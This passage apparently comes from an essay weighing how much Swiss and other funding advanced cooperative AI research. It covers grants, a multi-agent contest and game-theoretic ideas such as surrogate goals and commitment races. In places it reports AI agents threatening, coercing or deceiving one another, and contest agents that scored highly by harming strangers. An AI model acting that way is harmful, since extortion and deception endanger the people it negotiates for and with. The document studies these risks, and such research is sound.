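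One reading is that this research would have been funded anyway. ARIA already had a programme called Scaling Trust, which its *Funded projects* page lists as open for funding. The programme aims to let agents make secure contracts with each other at scale, without an intermediary. Such contracts are close to the conditional commitments that Tennenholtz studied, but ARIA's stated reasons are to preserve pluralism and make new kinds of coordination possible. Schmidt Sciences also had programmes on trustworthy AI and on AI agents.

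Both organisations also backed the British government's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project had £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics and game theory among its subjects. So these funders were willing to pay for AI safety and for some of the disciplines that cooperative AI uses, even if much of that money went to research on single systems.

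Alternatively, the foundation may have helped bring the money in. Schmidt Sciences says three papers inspired the call: *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA's case for Scaling Trust, and the foundation's report on multi-agent risks. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Dafoe, who co-founded the foundation, had by then spent years advising on safety at Google DeepMind. But he was interested in cooperation before the Swiss money arrived, so the grant doesn't explain his presence there.

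Both readings are probably partly right. At least two of the partners, ARIA and Google DeepMind, were already working on interacting agents, and the problem was becoming harder to ignore. Even without the foundation, at least one of them would probably have paid for outside research by the late 2020s. The foundation may still have brought the partners together sooner, or persuaded them to include questions they would have left out. Correspondence from before the announcement, with a record of who proposed the call and what each partner had already planned to spend, would show how much the foundation contributed.

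Applicants to the call must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. By backing the call, Google DeepMind endorsed the view that the market will leave some of this work undone.

The partners also departed from the older cooperative AI agenda. They exclude work on tools that help people cooperate, which Dafoe and colleagues had wanted, and work meant mainly to make agents better at cooperating in general. They also exclude research on simple games unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so they would probably exclude the experiments that introduced LOLA.

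Even a completely independent funding offer in 2026 would be poor evidence that others would have funded the field in 2021. Funders can now see AI agents sharing calendars and code, whereas in 2021 they would have had to fund work on a problem that had mostly not yet appeared.

### Other people's money for the Center on Long-Term Risk

Some evidence from those earlier years is a $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to support the research, general running costs and grantmaking of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). That year, an Open Philanthropy staff member also worked with CLR on guidelines for how their two camps should write about the far future. CLR expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Part of the grant's purpose may therefore have been to improve relations between the camps, rather than to fund research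 on bargaining.

CLR has continued to receive outside support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, lists $200,000 for CLR in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For 2026 it lists $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and is Open Philanthropy's main donor. All of this was general support, so the donors may have valued CLR's other work more than its research on cooperation. The fund's lists for 2024 to 2026 contain no grant to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which may not have applied.

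Given these grants, CLR would probably have survived in some form without its Swiss supporters, though perhaps with fewer staff. But it sometimes had more trouble finding people than money. In 2019 its grant fund gave away $221,306 and still had $600,000 it had been unable to distribute, partly because it could not hire someone to assess applications. Some of the Swiss money would have been easier to replace than the few people who knew which projects on s-risks were worth funding.

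### How far effort can redirect a technology

The four-step argument assumes that demand largely decides which research gets done. Dafoe has studied a broader version of this claim since his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people want. He told 80,000 Hours that people do make real choices, but that military and economic competition limits how long they can keep to them. In his main example, Japan gave up firearms and kept to its chosen way of life for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and forced it to modernise or submit.

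This makes him cautious about differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than related capabilities that can also do harm. It requires finding a workable path that others are not already taking and foreseeing where it leads, both of which are hard. Even a successful effort may only solve a problem sooner than companies eventually would have.

Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. People who were worried about AI safety developed it, and it then became essential to commercial chatbots. He suggested that without any investment in safety, it might have arrived about two years later, when the market demanded it.

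He still thinks early investment is worthwhile, and compares it to inventing the seatbelt before the car. AI systems will learn some cooperation anyway, since agents that cannot cooperate are less useful. Early work aims to make them better at it by the time they are powerful. He would therefore look for safety work that the market will not do in time.

Dafoe helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and works for an AI company, so he has a stake in both early philanthropy and commercial research. To his credit, he admits that much of what his foundation wants might have come anyway. But his two-year figure is a rough guess about a different technique, and the delay for cooperative AI could easily have been longer or shorter.

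On his account, a donor is easiest to replace where competition already rewards solving the problem, as it does for agents that book appointments. Competition may not reward restraint in making threats, because a company or government might prefer an agent that threatens effectively. A donor who funds research on restraint is therefore hard to replace, but for the same reason may struggle to get anyone to use the results.

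### What would probably exist anyway

Without these funders, most of the papers on interacting agents would probably still exist by now in some form, though some would have come later or from other authors. Studies that take a long time and have no obvious customer are the most likely to be missing.

The name "cooperative AI" would have been coined without the money, but it may have lasted only because of the foundation. Google DeepMind presents the 2026 call as "multi-agent safety", and Srinivasan and colleagues write about "multi-agent alignment". Without an organisation that used the older term in its name, "cooperative AI" might have remained the title of a few papers and a workshop.

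Some institutional support would also have appeared, most likely as a programme like Scaling Trust inside a larger funder. A separate charity for the subject would have been much less likely, because someone has to care a great deal about a problem to found an organisation for it before it becomes prominent. Large funders can add a programme once it does.

Concern about catastrophe would also have survived, since Critch and Krueger were already worried about extinction, and Tomašev and colleagues about a network that nobody controls. Work on extortion and failed bargaining is the part of the field most likely to have stayed very small. None of the three company-backed papers studies extortion. The long agenda for the 2026 call mentions threats only in passing, among the risks of letting agents delegate to each other, and has only one sentence on what should happen when agreements break down.

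## What the money bought and how much time it saved

The Swiss money would have made the most difference in research on extortion and failed bargaining, which other funders were least likely to support. Most of the money that passed through the foundation went elsewhere. By the end of 2024 the foundation had spent roughly a third of its $15 million, and most of its research grants had gone to established researchers for fairly ordinary multi-agent work. The main exception was the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which got most of its money directly from the Swiss funder.

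### Fifteen million dollars on paper

The Cooperative AI Foundation was slow to start spending, with only £12,750 in grants in the second half of 2022, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The 2024 figures below come from the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* gives the same income and spending totals.

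| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| **Grants** | £0.01 million | £1.81 million | £1.03 million |
| **All spending** | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |

Over these two and a half years the foundation spent £4.17 million (about $5.2 million at $1.25 to the pound), including £2.85 million on grants. Independent auditors checked the 2023 and 2024 accounts, so those accounts are better evidence than most of what the foundation publishes about itself.

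The accounts describe a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, of which $3 million arrived in 2024. This commitment is smaller than the one announced in 2021. The funder may have paid the difference before the four years began, or it may have promised less after its wealth fell in 2022. The grant agreement would show what happened.

Lack of money did not hold the foundation back. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications for research grants, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked for revisions to two more. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserves, although its own policy required only about £150,000. In 2019, CLR's grant fund had similarly been unable to give away all its money.

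So a promise half as large would have covered everything the foundation did up to the end of 2024. The full $15 million may have helped attract well-known trustees or reassured staff that their jobs would last, but it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as money spent on research.

### Twelve grants

In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve research grants totaling $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000. At $1.25 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro, that is about $3.1 million, or a fifth of the $15 million.

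The list and the accounts do not match exactly. The accounts include doctoral fellowships and leave out the Oxford grant, which probably predates July 2022. They also record £194,277 for Cornell University, which is almost exactly twice the $123,682 on the list once converted to dollars. Cornell may have received a second grant, or someone may have made a mistake.

The table adds two judgements to each grant. The first is whether the recipients had already published on a similar topic, since people who had would be more likely to continue with other money. The second is whether the topic is standard multi-agent research or specific to threats, commitment and catastrophic failure, which fewer funders would have supported. "Partly" in the last column means the project covers threats, commitment or catastrophic failure among other subjects.

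| Recipients and topic | Grant and first year | Already published on it? | Standard or specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon: a new laboratory | $500,000, 2021 | Yes, with Oesterheld in 2020 | Specific: catastrophic failures of cooperation |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford: learning among other learners | £166,370, 2021 | Yes: Foerster co-wrote the LOLA paper | Standard |
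| Hadfield-Menell, MIT: the Melting Pot contest | $134,175, 2023 | DeepMind had, in 2021 | Partly: bargaining and commitment |
| Khan, University College London: shaping how opponents learn | £10,000, 2023 | Others had, since LOLA | Standard |
| Halpern, Cornell: defining and signalling intentions | $123,682, 2023 | Yes, on defining intention | Partly: punishing unreliable signals |
| Barfuss, Bonn: how large groups learn to cooperate | €172,000, 2023 | Yes, on learning in social dilemmas | Standard |
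| Jaques, Washington, and Levine, Berkeley: negotiation by language models | $450,000, 2023 | Partly: on learning agents | Partly: deception and coercion |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard: leaders who commit to a strategy | $140,000, 2024 | Yes, on the same kind of game | Partly: commitment |
| Procaccia, Harvard: combining many people's preferences | $233,264, 2024 | Yes, on voting | Standard |
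| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford: how people judge helping and hindering | $500,000, 2024 | Yes, on judgements about physical events | Standard |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan: measuring cooperation | $347,424, 2024 | Yes, on multi-agent games | Standard |
| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington: norms for sharing resources | $293,574, 2024 | Yes, on models of cooperation | Standard |

Nine of the twelve groups had already published work close to their topic. Seven of the projects are standard multi-agent research and received about 57 per cent of the money. Only the Carnegie Mellon grant, 16 per cent of the total, is mainly about catastrophic failure. Some of these judgements are debatable. Halpern's project, for example, is mostly about what an intention is, and punishment is a small part of it.

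Foerster, Conitzer, Parkes, Wellman and Levine all had strong reputations before the foundation existed, so they could probably have raised money elsewhere. It is less certain that anyone else would have funded the same projects. A public research council might well have funded Procaccia in 2024, for instance, but to study a different question about voting.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants dealt more directly with conflict. In July 2025 it listed five more, worth about $560,000 in total, and mentioned another four that it had not yet published. One of the five pays a peace researcher at Uppsala University to measure how well AI systems can coerce. Another pays the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents might endanger international security.

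The foundation gave a third grant, of £74,344, to CLR, which had helped set it up, for research on how models might acquire goals such as spite. The funder also still had someone on the board. When Ruairi Donnelly resigned as a trustee in June 2025, Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda, joined on the same day. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Clifton as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

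### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

Conitzer's laboratory had $3.5 million in funding, including $3 million from the Swiss funder. That is more than all twelve grants on the foundation's list combined, so judging the funder only by the foundation's grants misses its largest investment in the subject.

Conitzer did not need the money to have a career. Duke University had promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011, making him its youngest, as Carnegie Mellon University noted when it hired him to lead the new laboratory. He was also already writing with Caspar Oesterheld.

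The money paid for people and a shared programme. In its original announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation invited applications from postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and the laboratory later ran workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a 2023 agenda by Conitzer and Oesterheld for the game theory of highly advanced agents, was the laboratory's main statement of purpose.

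Much of the laboratory's work starts from ways AI agents differ from people. Conitzer argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer* that researchers too often model artificial agents on themselves and so overlook designs that could avoid familiar tragedies. Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate after reading each other's code, are a simple example. The drawback, Conitzer adds, is that many of our intuitions about game theory no longer hold. In the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) called the laboratory's main concern "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

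These statements don't show what Conitzer would have studied without the money. He would probably have kept publishing on the subject with Oesterheld or others, as one interest among several. It is hard to think of another funder that would have offered $3.5 million in 2021 for a whole group devoted to it. A reasonable guess is that much less than half of the laboratory's work would have happened without the money. One could check this by comparing the topics of his and his students' papers in the three years before he moved with those in the three years after.

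### The post at Oxford

The foundation's other early grant, first announced as $200,000, allowed Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new group as its first postdoctoral researcher. The foundation credits the grant only with helping the laboratory "to scale faster". This is believable, because a new professor has few people who can supervise students or draft the next proposal, so an extra colleague helps more early on than later.

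The time saved depends on how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. European and American public money had helped fund Foerster's earlier research, and another funder might have paid for the post a year or two later. In that case, the foundation bought a year or two of one person's work and whatever the group gained from growing early. Foerster's other grant applications from 2021 would give a good idea of the delay.

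The group studies agents that take into account, and sometimes influence, how others learn, continuing research that began with LOLA. The £10,000 grant to Akbir Khan in London extended this research by funding tests of existing methods against new learners and in more complex games. But Schroeder de Witt was also interested in climate policy and human–AI interaction, so counting all his time as cooperative AI would probably overstate the grant's contribution to the field.

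### A contest that rewarded the wrong thing

Melting Pot is a collection of small simulated worlds for testing how agents treat strangers. DeepMind built it without the foundation's help, and *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) appeared only two months after the Swiss commitment. The foundation's grant to MIT paid for a contest at NeurIPS 2023 that was based on Melting Pot and included new scenarios.

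The foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase and 23 reached the last. The grant money comes to about $5,800 per finalist. The organisers tested each finalist's agents in 51 unfamiliar scenarios alongside unfamiliar agents, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier method.

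The winner wrote separate rules for each of the four worlds, including rules for telling teammates from strangers, and did not train its agents at all. Several teams scored highly while their agents treated everyone else badly. In one recording, two agents from the same team kill the only stranger and then peacefully divide the territory between them. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the abilities behind each team's results and found that the top entries tended to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation.

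The contest therefore partly failed as a measure of cooperation, but was more useful as a trial of how to measure it. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should also count what happens to the strangers and stop teams from winning by excelling in only a few worlds.

DeepMind could easily have run the contest without the grant, since it owned the test, supplied several of the organisers and was a co-sponsor. But the test had already been public for two years, and Trivedi and colleagues knew of no earlier contest that compared cooperation between learning agents so broadly. The contest may well have happened when it did because of the grant. Neither the foundation's description of the grant nor the organisers' conclusions cover what the organisers would have done without it.

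A second contest, for language models, ran in 2024, again on a DeepMind platform. Entrants had to improve the code around a given model and could not choose a more powerful one. The foundation counted 878 submissions from 197 participants, of which 15 beat the best baseline. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) found that some agents did moderately well at haggling but poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

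### Students and summer schools

The doctoral fellowships began in late 2024, with 150 applications and 16 offers. Eight offers were for full funding and eight for other support, such as a place in the community. Fellowships cost £278,142 that year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for the next cohort of 14 and calls this a 35 per cent rise, although the rise from 150 would be 60 per cent. Interest was growing by either figure, as one would expect while companies were putting AI agents on the market.

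The summer schools had about 50 participants in 2023, 46 in 2024 and, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, more than 65 in 2025. After the 2024 school, 74 per cent of participants said they felt more motivated to work in the field. This is encouraging, but people usually feel motivated at the end of a summer school, and these participants were answering their host. The foundation also paid for places on two existing training programmes. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes how one of the supported scholars developed a way to measure the power of language-model agents.

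Niklas Lauffer's experience suggests that the fellowship money helped people already in the field meet each other. Lauffer studied cooperation between agents at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, at the centre that had announced its own plans for such research in 2020. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, he says the best part of the fellowship was the other fellows, because the field is small and it can be hard to find people with similar problems. He was then about to join Google DeepMind. Nothing in his account suggests that he would have chosen a different subject without the fellowship, though he might have been more isolated.

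### Can small grants to well-known researchers change much?

A sceptic could fairly describe the foundation's programme as a dozen grants, averaging about $260,000, mostly to professors already doing similar work. The Swedish study of targeted grants found that winners moved towards a funder's topic no faster than rejected applicants did. The foundation's phrase about Oxford, "to scale faster", also suggests that the group would have grown without its help.

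Its defenders can reply that even a small grant may change a topic, train a student or pay for a test that other people use. There is some evidence for each. The Stanford group had built models of how people judge the causes of physical events, and the grant paid for the group to extend those models to agents that help or hinder each other. Khan went from a £10,000 student project to a job at Anthropic, and kept working on cooperation long enough to co-write the report on the first contest. As for shared tests, more than a hundred outside teams entered that contest, and Paliskara and colleagues cited cooperation tests that Conitzer had co-written.

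Neither side has compared researchers who got this money with similar researchers who didn't. The Stanford group might have made the same extension with other money, and the Swedish study covered different sciences and a different kind of funder. More than 340 applicants were rejected in the 2024 grant round alone, and someone could compare their later work with that of the winners. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), the foundation itself accepts that it is too early to judge the long-term effect of its grants because many of the projects are unfinished.

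For now, the sceptic has the better case on existing topics in multi-agent learning, where the recipients had track records, other funders and good reason to continue. The reply to the sceptic is stronger for tests and training, which help people who never receive a grant and which individual researchers have less reason to fund.

### From additional work to time saved

Even without that comparison, one can work out how much the answer depends on replacement:

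*additional work = grants × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)*

The grants on the foundation's list total roughly $3 million. If 80 per cent of the work would have happened anyway, the foundation added $0.6 million of research, compared with $2.4 million if only 20 per cent would have. This calculation leaves out whatever other funders did with the money they saved.

To convert this into time, suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year, which is about right if the Oxford grant covered two years. The time saved is how long the other researchers on a topic would have needed to do the additional work themselves. The numbers of other researchers in the table are invented, because nobody has counted them.

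| Topic and money | Other researchers | Time saved if 80% would have happened anyway | Time saved if 20% would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent research in general, $3 million | 300 | 1 week | 1 month |
| Catastrophic failures of cooperation, the foundation's $500,000 for Carnegie Mellon | 6 | 2 months | 8 months |
| The same, with the Swiss funder's $3 million added | 6 | 14 months | 4 years 8 months |

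In the first row, $0.6 million pays for six years of one person's work, which 300 people would complete in about a week. The number of other researchers affects the result far more than the share of the work that would have happened anyway. Doubling the number of other researchers from six to twelve would halve every figure in the last two rows. Research progress isn't proportional to hours worked, and one good idea from Carnegie Mellon could be more valuable than all the work in the first row. But the calculation shows why the same funder could have made almost no difference to the field as a whole while advancing one neglected part of it by years.

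The Swiss commitment came in May 2021, and Google DeepMind and its partners announced their larger call in June 2026. If those partners would have acted by then even without the foundation, it brought dedicated funding forward by at most about five years.

Five years is an upper limit on the head start, because nobody knows what other funders would have done between 2021 and 2026 if no one had been funding the area. One of them might have stepped in in 2023, when developers began to build agents on language models. The limit also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the foundation did not help to persuade its partners. If it did, the larger call might have come later without it, or not at all, and the head start could be longer than five years.

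The real head start was shorter for most of the money. Only two of the twelve grants began in 2021, and the other ten began in 2023 or 2024. Researchers could typically start work two or three years before the 2026 call.

Some of that lead may also have lost its value. The 2026 call limits research with simple games, which suggests its funders doubt that such results, by themselves, carry over to realistic agents. If they are right, the early work at Oxford on how small agents learn from each other may not help much with today's systems. The more useful head start probably began in 2023, when Jaques and Levine received $450,000 to test how language models negotiate, deceive and cooperate.

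## Questions that suffering-focused researchers added

Apart from CLR's funding, its staff and grantees may have changed what the field studies by raising questions that nobody else was asking. The best candidates are surrogate goals, a program that cooperates by simulating its opponent, commitment races, normative disagreement, and spite in AI systems. How much credit CLR's staff and grantees deserve for each idea depends on whether outsiders already had something similar and whether any adopted it.

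### Surrogate goals

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a surrogate goal with this example. Bob tells his agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to make the agent give in, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses.

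Alice must believe that the agent really cares about its surrogate goal, and the agent may have to give in slightly more readily to threats against that goal so that she prefers to make them. A surrogate goal leaves her chance of winning unchanged, whereas an agent that never gave in to any threat would be simpler but would remove that chance, giving her reason to resist the arrangement.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it and published it the next year. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* called the new goal a "honeypot" and presented it as a way to avoid the worst outcomes of extortion. His later *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses obstacles, including private information, since each side may not know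 how attractive the various threats are to the other.

At least one outsider, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, independently considered an idea similar to surrogate goals in an article on "hyperexistential risk", meaning outcomes worse than extinction. So people can think of surrogate goals without putting suffering first, though worrying about fates worse than death probably helps. CLR's staff and former staff were the ones who kept working on the idea.

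### A war without armies

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned the idea into a general theory. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Theirs is "safe" because it does not require guessing how the negotiations would otherwise have gone.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and its victim −5. Both commissions therefore raise armies whatever else they decide, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

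The two governments can do better by giving their commissions the same instruction. If the other commission has it too, each commission is to raise no army but treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions must treat it | Without armies, as the countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
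| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. For the countries, only the top row changes, from −3 each to 1 each. Neither government had to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserved the desert, though the size of the gain does depend on the chance of war. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so without the instruction war would break out one time in 16. The instruction raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

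The argument needs two mild-sounding assumptions about the commissions. The commissions must never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels.

The idea of safe Pareto improvements came from a suffering-focused group, but public money helped to develop it. The US National Science Foundation sponsored the conference version of the paper, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2021).

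### Does a harmless war make everyone more aggressive?

Vojta Kovařík, who did most of his work on the subject during a trial at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought the theory overlooked how governments choose their commissions. The commissions may play the new game exactly like the old one, but governments that know a clash has become harmless have less reason to avoid appointing hotheads.

His main example is a merchant who sends caravans through a forest where bandits wait. Normally the bandits come armed and the caravan hands over part of its goods. Under a safe Pareto improvement, the bandits would come unarmed and the caravan would behave as if they were armed.

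| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan has orders to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan has orders to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan's orders stay the same, both sides gain 1. But once the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does much better with a caravan that resists. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed, because they get −1 that way and would get −2 if they fought such a caravan with weapons. They would have had 3 if nobody had thought of the agreement.

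Kovařík's argument applies to the bandits, whom few people will feel sorry for, but also to rangers who charge a toll for keeping the forest free of monsters. If the rangers lose money, they leave, and then the merchant loses as well. This can happen without anyone planning it, because merchants might find over the years that tougher guards bring home more goods.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, CLR's 2026 plan for this work, DiGiovanni accepts that the problem is real and looks for conditions that would prevent it. One condition is that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side joins the agreement. A stricter one is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. For example, an agent that demands 60 per cent of a disputed resource from everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it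 would have demanded only 50 per cent had it not expected most of its opponents to join.

It could help if an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. The agent that sets the demands would then genuinely care about the threats that might follow, and would have no reason to be reckless. DiGiovanni does not yet know which of the two conditions is necessary. Kovařík's objection has therefore become part of the research programme, which is a reasonable response, but nobody has fully answered it.

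He also objected that people would still have to agree on *which* improvement to use, and might fight over that instead. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer called renegotiation. Suppose one AI system demands half of a resource, and another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause to its program under which they fight without the device if both programs have such a clause and their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what the systems believe, each prefers to have the clause, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

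Kovařík also wondered why people don't already do this if it works. DiGiovanni replied that they sometimes have. Armies have let two champions fight in their place, and some Native American warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

If safe Pareto improvements are so useful, advanced AI systems might discover them without help, and DiGiovanni thinks they probably will. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argues for working on them now because people or early AI systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then left nobody to approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The research is less valuable if AI systems would probably find the idea anyway, and CLR deserves some credit for saying so. Kovařík, commenting on CLR's agenda, asked for a list of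 scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help, which suggests that even an expert reader did not find the practical case very concrete.

### Bets and burning money

The theory has grown quickly since 2024. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends it to cases where a third party decides which game two other people play, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with commitments that others can check only afterwards.

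*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes an agreement between two players in a game of Chicken. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Under the agreement, the players first write their choices on paper. If both write "dare", they swerve in reality, which gives them 6 in total, but they pay an outsider 24 between them. Each ends up with −9, the same as if both had dared.

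The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. The players share that money. Unlike the merchant, they still bear the full loss from a clash, so selling the right gives them no new reason to be aggressive afterward. Before the sale, however, they have a reason to commit to being more aggressive, because that would raise the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the players make no such commitments.

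They also generated 50,000 random games at each size from three to nine options per player. Safe Pareto improvements were much more common when the players could pay each other.

The first experiments with language models appeared in April 2026, more than eight years after Baumann's post. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried to make models respond to both in the same way. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate requests. In those requests, the model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

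A surrogate goal should not change how a model treats the burning of banknotes when there is no threat. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-request method changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. The tests used models far behind the best of 2026, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Surrogate goals help only if the threatener switches to the harmless threat, and the experiments did not test this because they covered only the target's side.

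### Cooperation by simulation

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. In his 2018 paper on robust program equilibrium, Oesterheld replaced the proof with a simulation. For the two farms on one aquifer, his program would be:

*With a probability of 5 per cent, hold back. Otherwise, run the other program to see what it does against this one, and do the same.*

When two copies of this program simulate each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends, because each run has a 5 per cent chance of being the last. The chain has 20 runs on average, and fewer than one chain in 100 goes past 100 runs. The last run holds back, the run before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both farms hold back and earn 3. Against a farm that always pumps, this program holds back only one time in 20, so that farm earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average.

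Oesterheld compared the program to tit-for-tat and showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once. His version needs no shared system of logic and usually needs much less computation than a search for proofs.

It does not extend easily to three players. Each run would have a 95% chance of not stopping, and would then have to simulate two opponents. That makes 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new runs on average, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, CLR's Emery Cooper was by then working with Oesterheld on a version for larger groups.

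Others would probably have found this idea the soonest of the five. Researchers at MIRI had already published a harder solution, and anyone who found the proofs too slow could have tried simulation.

### Commitment races

Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. If only one does so, the other's best reply is to accept 40 per cent. So each has a reason to commit quickly, before it has thought much about the consequences or learned much about its rival. If commitments take time to verify, both may commit before learning that the other has, and their demands will total 120 per cent of the resource.

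Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. To avoid one, each system could promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made one too, but DiGiovanni explains that this may fail because a rival that knows about the promise has more reason to demand a lot.

Much of this was familiar. Thomas Schelling was writing about threats and commitments in 1960, and two locked-in demands produce the same disaster as two drivers who both refuse to swerve in Chicken. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that Dafoe and colleagues also considered, in their 2020 agenda, how AI systems that can read each other's code might find aggressive commitments more attractive. Kokotajlo added the emphasis on haste. This is a useful warning because AI systems may be able to bind their successors long before anyone understands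 bargaining between them, but it is a smaller step beyond existing work than safe Pareto improvements were.

### Disagreement about what is fair

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see what it means to cooperate. This is not true when two friends want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose that if they go together, each gets 3 at their favourite concert and 2 at the other, and that they get nothing if they go alone. Going together to either concert is cooperative, but the friends disagree about which one to choose.

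Suppose a company trains a pair of AI agents on this problem many times. Half the training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. Partners from the same run always meet and average 2.5, while partners from separate runs miss each other half the time and average 1.25.

Julian Stastny and five co-authors, including Clifton and Dafoe, examined this problem in 2021 under the name "normative disagreement". They used LOLA, the learning rule that takes the other agent's learning into account. LOLA agents from separate training runs still cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that year that in a repeated version of the concert problem, they often reached outcomes that could have been better for both. As a partial remedy, the team trained each agent in several ideas of fairness and let the agents first negotiate over which to apply.

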